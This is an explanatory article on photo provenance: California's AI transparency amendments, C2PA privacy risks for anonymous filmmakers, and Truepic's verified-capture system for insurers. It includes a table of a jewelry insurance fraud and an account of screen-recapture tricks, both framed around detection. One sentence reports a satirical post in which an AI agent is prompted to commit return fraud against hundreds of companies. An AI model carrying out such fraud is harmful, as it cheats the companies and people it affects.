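SB 1000, as given in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), requires the hidden record to include the provider, the AI system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Without that last item, someone could discredit a genuine photograph by running it through an AI editor. Providers must make the record extremely hard to remove, to the extent technically feasible. The original law covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 dropped this threshold, along with the duty to offer users a visible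 label. Viewers will therefore depend on platforms to make the hidden record visible.

GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the other amendment, which sets the platforms' duties. From January, platforms must tell users clearly whether a file has a record and which AI system or camera the record names, and let users inspect the details. They may not knowingly strip this information from uploads or downloads where keeping it is technically feasible. If the Post repeated its test in January and got the same result, many of the platforms would have to explain to California's attorney general why they couldn't keep the record. Under the 2025 text in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

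The camera rule comes closest to what McGregor has long wanted. It covers phones, so it could lead to the default signing that Qualcomm's chips make possible but most phone makers haven't turned on. An analysis of the California Legislature's *AB 2713* describes the plan as AI developers disclosing that their content is "fake" and device makers disclosing that theirs is "real". "Real" is an overstatement, since a phone can attach an accurate record to a photo of a screen. The rule also applies only to devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028 onward, so older phones will keep taking unsigned pictures for years.

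Early compliance was poor. In August, Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 AI companies that had enough users to fall under the original California law. Seven appeared to have no public detection tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognized every test image from its own generator. The law also can't do much about a hoaxer who runs a modified AI model at home.

### How a record could expose a source

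Records that help a photographer prove where a picture came from can also help a government or an employer find the photographer. Gregory (2023), who leads WITNESS, brought this concern to Congress, drawing on three decades of experience helping human rights defenders make trustworthy footage and protect themselves from attack. Gregory argues that people should be able to learn how a piece of media was made without learning who made it. If governments or platforms required a name, people filming police violence might have to risk their safety to be believed.

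WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (2026) shows how this could happen without any such requirement. Masnick retells one of its scenarios in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026). A documentary filmmaker records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to investigative reporters anonymously. She uses no AI, but her distribution partners require her to use production software that supports C2PA. When prompted during installation, she entered her name, email address and country. The software adds her identity to her files by default, so the footage she sends could reveal who she is, even though nobody forced her to identify herself.

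WITNESS's objection is harder to dismiss because the organization does not oppose provenance. It has contributed to technical standards and, as Masnick notes, generally supports AI transparency rules.

C2PA's defenders can fairly reply that the standard does not require a name. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes how the coalition moved identity out of its core specification. An editor can also redact the statement containing a name without breaking the original signature, because that signature covers a list of hashes, one for each statement in the record. The editor's new record shows that something was removed. Under California's law, platforms don't have to keep or display personal information, and an AI provider's checking tool may not reveal it unless the person has expressly consented.

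These are good answers to the charge that provenance has to identify people, but they would not have protected the filmmaker. She filled in the optional name field long before she had a reason to hide her identity. Redaction helps only if she knows her name is there and removes it before sharing the file. SB 1000 requires AI providers to warn people who agree to reveal personal information that they can't retract it from copies already in circulation. Even without her name, the certificate may point to her, or an employer who knows who was in the building may identify her from the time and camera model.

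Stronger anonymity has drawbacks. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, describes a photographer who signs under a pseudonym with a self-made certificate. This works with the current standard, but it proves only that the signer controls a particular key, not that they are, say, an accredited journalist. Viewers also need some other way to get the certificate and decide whether to trust it. Paquin finds that the most private methods require changes to the standard or further processing of the signed file.

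The filmmaker could instead give the original to a newsroom she trusts. The reporters could check it, remove the record and publish the footage under their own signature. Viewers would then have to trust the newsroom, as they always have with anonymous sources. Software could also help by leaving names out unless the user adds them, and by showing the whole record before exporting a file. California's camera rule doesn't require the owner's name, but it will make some record the default on every new phone, including the phones of people who have never heard of Content Credentials and won't know there is a record to remove.

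## Verified photographs for insurers and inspectors

Insurers were among Truepic's customers several years before the C2PA existed. An insurer can tell a claimant which camera app to use and refuse any other picture, so Truepic didn't need anyone else online to cooperate.

McGregor described the early app in Digital Trends' *How a blockchain-based digital photo notary is fighting fraud and fake news*. The interview dates from 2017 or later, since Mounir Ibrahim had already left the State Department for Truepic. McGregor said the phone was only a "lens" and the real camera was software on Truepic's server. When the driver photographed the dented door, the server stamped the picture with its own time, so changing the phone's clock had no effect. It checked the phone's GPS position against nearby Wi-Fi signals and air pressure, looked for signs of fraud, and sent a hash to the Bitcoin blockchain.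 This took about 12 seconds after the driver pressed the shutter button, but the permanent entry came later because Bitcoin adds a block only about every ten minutes.

Each photo also carried a Truepic logo and a serial number that opened a verification page. An adjuster could use the page to check that nobody had pasted the logo onto another picture.

Bitcoin played a modest role by letting anyone confirm that a hash had existed by a certain time and that Truepic hadn't replaced it since. But if the server's tests had passed a fake, the blockchain would have preserved the fake's hash too.

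### From Bitcoin to signatures

Truepic changed the design in 2022 with Lens, a software kit that puts its camera inside other companies' apps. PetaPixel covered it that May in *Truepic Lens Assures a Photo’s Authenticity at the Moment of Capture*. Truepic's engineering director, Jason Slack, explains the change in a case study by Keyfactor (2023), which supplied the new certificate software. The old system had to process every picture on Truepic's servers before storing its hash in Bitcoin, and Slack's team expected this to become a bottleneck as other apps adopted Lens. Digital signatures let companies authenticate photos without uploading them to Truepic, which was also better for privacy. Truepic set up its own certificate authority because it handled hundreds of millions of photos and didn't want to pay an outsider for each certificate.

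Truepic also wanted other companies to be able to use the system. Around 2020 its vice president Sherif Hanna told Wharton's Mack Institute that the technology wouldn't scale if it remained proprietary, and that Truepic planned to build a consortium around an open standard. That consortium became the C2PA. Truepic (2023) adds that the C2PA specification soon required companies that followed it to have certificates anyway.

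Truepic Vision, the inspection service that insurers use, changed more slowly. In 2023 it still ran on the first-generation system, which used Bitcoin. In two 2026 announcements about Vision, Truepic mentioned a cryptographic seal but not Bitcoin.

Truepic calls the method "controlled capture" in both generations. The customer takes a new photo or video in an app that checks the device, time and place and immediately seals the result.

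### Three kinds of visual risk

In his late 2025 essay *Why you need to understand Visual Risk today*, McGregor explains why a business would want verified photographs. He uses "visual risk" to mean the weaknesses in digital images that make fraud and deception possible, and he divides it into three parts.

The business first needs to know that light striking a sensor produced the picture's pixels and that nobody altered them afterward. McGregor proposes having a policyholder take a new picture of the damaged car in a special app instead of uploading one from the phone's gallery.

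The second is the metadata, the time, date and location stored with the picture. An iPhone owner can edit all three from the photo gallery, and the recipient can't see that they changed. Hundreds of apps can also give a phone a false location before it takes the picture.

The third is the device and its surroundings. An owner may have removed the phone's built-in protections or installed modified firmware that feeds false data to the camera app. McGregor wants businesses to use device attestation, in which the phone proves that it is running unmodified software before the app accepts its pictures. He also wants them to encrypt the connection between the phone and the server, because someone could intercept a picture on the way.

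McGregor sells the product he describes, but other evidence supports his point that AI is only part of the problem. He writes that one of the easiest frauds is to reuse a genuine picture. The National Insurance Crime Bureau (2025) describes an appraiser who submitted 170 duplicate photos over two years, on claims for which the insurer paid more than $1 million. Even a perfect detector of AI images would have flagged none of them if the originals were genuine. The bureau also notes that a claimant who changes insurers can reuse a photo of old damage, because the new insurer has no copy.

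### The jewelry fraud, step by step

McGregor's best example is someone who wants to insure a piece of jewelry they don't own, a fraud that a new, unedited photograph doesn't prevent.

| What the fraudster does | What could catch it |
|---|---|
| Goes to a department store and sets the phone to report a home address | A location check that compares GPS with Wi-Fi and other signals, or a device check if the phone has been modified |
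| Photographs the jewelry in the insurer's own app | No image test, because the picture is new and the jewelry is real |
| Obtains a policy, since the photo appears to show the jewelry at home | The insurer's own review, if the app has flagged the location |
| Reports the jewelry lost several months later | No photo check, because there is nothing left to photograph |
| Collects the payment | A request for a receipt or other proof of purchase |

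Detecting this fraud depends almost entirely on the location check, which has to catch it months before anyone makes a claim. According to Truepic's *Fraud Prevention And Detection*, Vision confirms the time with a separate timestamp authority, tests whether the GPS data are genuine, and searches for earlier uses of the image online and in previous inspections. The timestamp and image search wouldn't help here, because the fraudster took a new picture at the stated time.

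A more patient fraudster could borrow the jewelry from a friend and photograph it at home, and the photo would pass every check. Only evidence outside the photo, such as a receipt, would show who owned the jewelry.

### Photographs of photographs

McGregor told Digital Trends that early users had tried the simpler trick of finding a picture of a damaged car online and photographing the screen with Truepic's camera. This trick, called rebroadcast, produces a new file with a genuine time, place and signature. Liu, Amiri Sani and colleagues (2025) call it a recapture attack and describe it as very effective against every technique that relies on provenance.

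McGregor mentioned two kinds of test. One looks for moiré, the ripples that appear when the grid of dots on a screen doesn't line up with the grid of sensors in the camera. The other checks whether the scene is flat. If the driver moves the phone slightly, a nearby mirror shifts across the picture more than the garage wall behind it, whereas everything on a computer screen moves together. Truepic keeps its exact methods secret. McGregor said they worked "with a high degree of accuracy" but gave no error rate.

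These tests are a form of detection, the approach McGregor considers inadequate for the internet. Detection is easier here because Truepic controls the camera and can collect extra readings or ask for another angle. But a forger can photograph a sharper screen or a good print, and the tests may flag a real close-up of a scratched door because the door is nearly flat. A buyer should ask how many rebroadcast photos the tests miss and how many genuine photos they flag.

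### Did McGregor retreat?

In 2023 McGregor wanted every AI-generated file to carry a signature. By late 2025 he wrote that C2PA credentials and watermarks such as SynthID are "often stripped or lost as images move across the internet". He argued that securing the capture itself was the only way to guarantee authentic pixels.

This is a retreat from the 2023 plan for the open internet, which depended on platforms keeping the records and showing them to viewers. Most platforms weren't doing that. But McGregor hadn't abandoned the plan. In September 2025 he still forecast Content Credentials on billions of devices, and the visual risk essay recommends sealing verified photos in a format such as C2PA.

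McGregor's claim is narrower and better when the customer is an insurer. The picture goes straight from the app to the insurer, so no social network can strip its record. This is also close to Truepic's original business, which McGregor told Kaptur included insurance claims, property records and selfies that employees took to clock in to work.

"Guarantee" is still too strong a word. McGregor concedes later in the essay that verification can't fully guarantee authenticity if the phone's hardware or software isn't secure. Rebroadcast can also defeat verification on a secure phone.

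### Insurers, warranties and recalls

Truepic has spent years fitting Vision into software that claims departments already use. Guidewire (2019), which makes claims software, announced that adjusters could order a Truepic inspection inside its claims program instead of making a visit. Truepic's *Newsroom* lists several similar agreements in 2026. In May the company joined Xactware, a set of programs for managing and estimating property claims from the insurance data company Verisk. In June it announced a link with Cotality for home and construction loans, and on 29 September its authentication became available in Verisk's ClaimSearch.

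Truepic explains that with Xactware, the adjuster requests an inspection and the policyholder receives a secure link. The link opens a camera that prompts the policyholder for each picture. The adjuster then gets the sealed photos and a fraud report, which draws on more than 50 checks for AI images, photographed screens, odd metadata and other warning signs.

ClaimSearch could help with the reused photos. According to Verisk's *The Democratization of Fraud*, participating insurers have contributed more than 600 million images to a shared database. That gives a new insurer a chance to recognize a dent that another company has already paid for. Truepic has also built its own network, which warns customers about suspicious activity seen elsewhere.

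Warranty claims are simpler, because the customer usually still has the broken product. Truepic (2026) announced in August that OtterBox, which makes phone cases, had used Vision for more than 100,000 warranty claims in under four months. Customers took less than 60 seconds on average to open the camera and submit their pictures. For recalls, Truepic suggests that a manufacturer can ask the owner to cut a defective appliance's power cord and photograph it, which avoids the cost of shipping the appliance back.

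Truepic's *Photo and video authentication for faster decisions* reports that Vision has captured more than 100 million photos and videos, that customers complete 80% of inspections, and that 70% of requests take less than ten minutes. A manager at Ford's warranty business says Vision cut on-site inspections, which had each taken one to two days to come back, by 24%. Another customer says it detected fraud several times and "killed the deal".

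All these numbers come from Truepic or from customers it chose to quote. The claims about speed are believable, since taking a few photos is quicker than waiting for a visitor. The effect on fraud is much harder to judge. The OtterBox announcement doesn't include the number of false claims stopped or honest ones delayed. An insurer could measure the effect by randomly assigning some claimants to controlled capture and others to ordinary uploads, then investigating a sample from both groups.

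Independent evidence that insurers have a fraud problem is easier to find than independent evidence that Truepic solves it. O’Hanlon (2026) reported in *Aviva stops ‘record levels of claims fraud’ as AI is abused* that Aviva, a British insurer, stopped a record amount of claims fraud in 2025 and that fraudsters were increasingly using AI-generated images and documents. The record could reflect more fraud, better detection, or both.

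### When an AI system reads the claim

In his October 2026 article, Ibrahim extends the argument from human adjusters to AI systems. AI now makes or influences decisions from drone strikes to car insurance claims, he writes, and many of those decisions depend on pictures. He wants a verifiable link to reality to be required whenever AI is used for anything consequential. Otherwise, he argues, automation will spread fraud faster. He mentions a satirical post in which the technologist Nikita Bier used a single prompt to tell an AI agent to commit return fraud against hundreds of companies.

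Ibrahim doubts that AI will learn to catch the fakes by itself. Fraudsters can choose models that leave no signal, and simple changes to a date or location may leave nothing in the pixels to detect. AI models' poor results on edited photographs support his view for now. He also calls authentication "not a silver bullet", which is fair, because an AI system can misread authentic photographs too.

McGregor's examples need different solutions. An insurer can have a claimant use a particular camera, and an army can make its own drones sign their video. But neither can make a bystander sign a clip that turns up online, even though such a clip is sometimes the best evidence available.

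For insurance, Ibrahim relies on a Verisk (2026) survey of 300 American claims professionals at manager level or above, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. Of these respondents, 98% agreed that AI editing tools were fueling a rise in digital media fraud, 99% had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents, and only 32% were very confident they could identify deepfakes.

The 99% figure can't show how common the fraud is, because a manager who has seen one altered invoice in a career counts the same as one who sees ten a day. Verisk also has a commercial interest in the result, since it uses the survey to sell its own image detection service and is now Truepic's partner.

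The consumer half of the survey, with 1,000 respondents, gives a more practical reason for controlled capture. Of those respondents, 36% said they were at least somewhat likely to retouch a photo or document slightly if it helped their claim, even against the insurer's rules. Respondents considered many other edits innocent, and 52% thought it acceptable to adjust brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see. Detection software might flag such a picture, and the insurer would then have to work out whether the customer was committing fraud or trying to help. A camera that sends the picture directly to the insurer avoids this problem for both the insurer and the customer.

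### Claims that don't fit the app

A driver who dents a car door with a hammer can still take a photo that passes every check, and the seal may make the adjuster less suspicious. An inspector who sees the car in person might notice that the dent doesn't match the driver's story, so an insurer that replaces inspections with photos could stop some frauds and miss others.

Some customers won't use the app at all. Truepic's own 80% completion rate means about 200 of every 1,000 requests go unfinished. Suppose 50 of those 200 people were dishonest and gave up when they saw the special camera. The other 150 would be honest, perhaps with an old phone, a poor connection or little patience. An insurer that treated every unfinished request as a sign of fraud would be wrong three times out of four. It needs another option for these people, such as a visit, that is inconvenient enough to deter fraudsters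 without punishing everyone else.

The hardest cases involve evidence from before the claim. A homeowner can photograph a water stain for the insurer a week later, but not the water pouring through the ceiling. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Airbnb Traveller Hit With A$1,700 Damage Claim* (2026) reported that a host had allegedly used an AI-generated picture of a flood to seek payment from a guest. The guest disputed the photo, and Airbnb later rejected the claim. If Airbnb had required controlled capture, the host would have needed a real flood to photograph, but an honest host who had already mopped the floor could not have photographed the flood either.

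Insurers can avoid part of this problem by asking for controlled photos when they sell the policy. These give the adjuster a reliable "before" picture, though they don't record the damage.

Insurers can also make the opposite error and reject something real. In *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries*, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in September that Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the British claims firm Woodgate & Clark, was concerned that people were dismissing genuine claim footage as AI. In Verisk's survey, 35% of insurers said too many false alarms were a leading problem with detection tools, and 36% of consumers listed the denial of a legitimate claim over a wrongly flagged photo or document among their top concerns.

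Ibrahim had seen this problem as a diplomat working on Syria. He told Digital Trends that members of the UN Security Council had dismissed pictures of atrocities because nobody could prove they were authentic. The homeowner with a video of the flood has a similar problem. An insurer's app can't help her, because she had no reason to open it while the water was coming in. A phone that signed everything by default, as Google's Pixel 10 does for photos from its own camera app, might have given her a signed record. So even insurers, who can choose the camera for most claims, could benefit from McGregor's older and less successful plan to put signatures everywhere.
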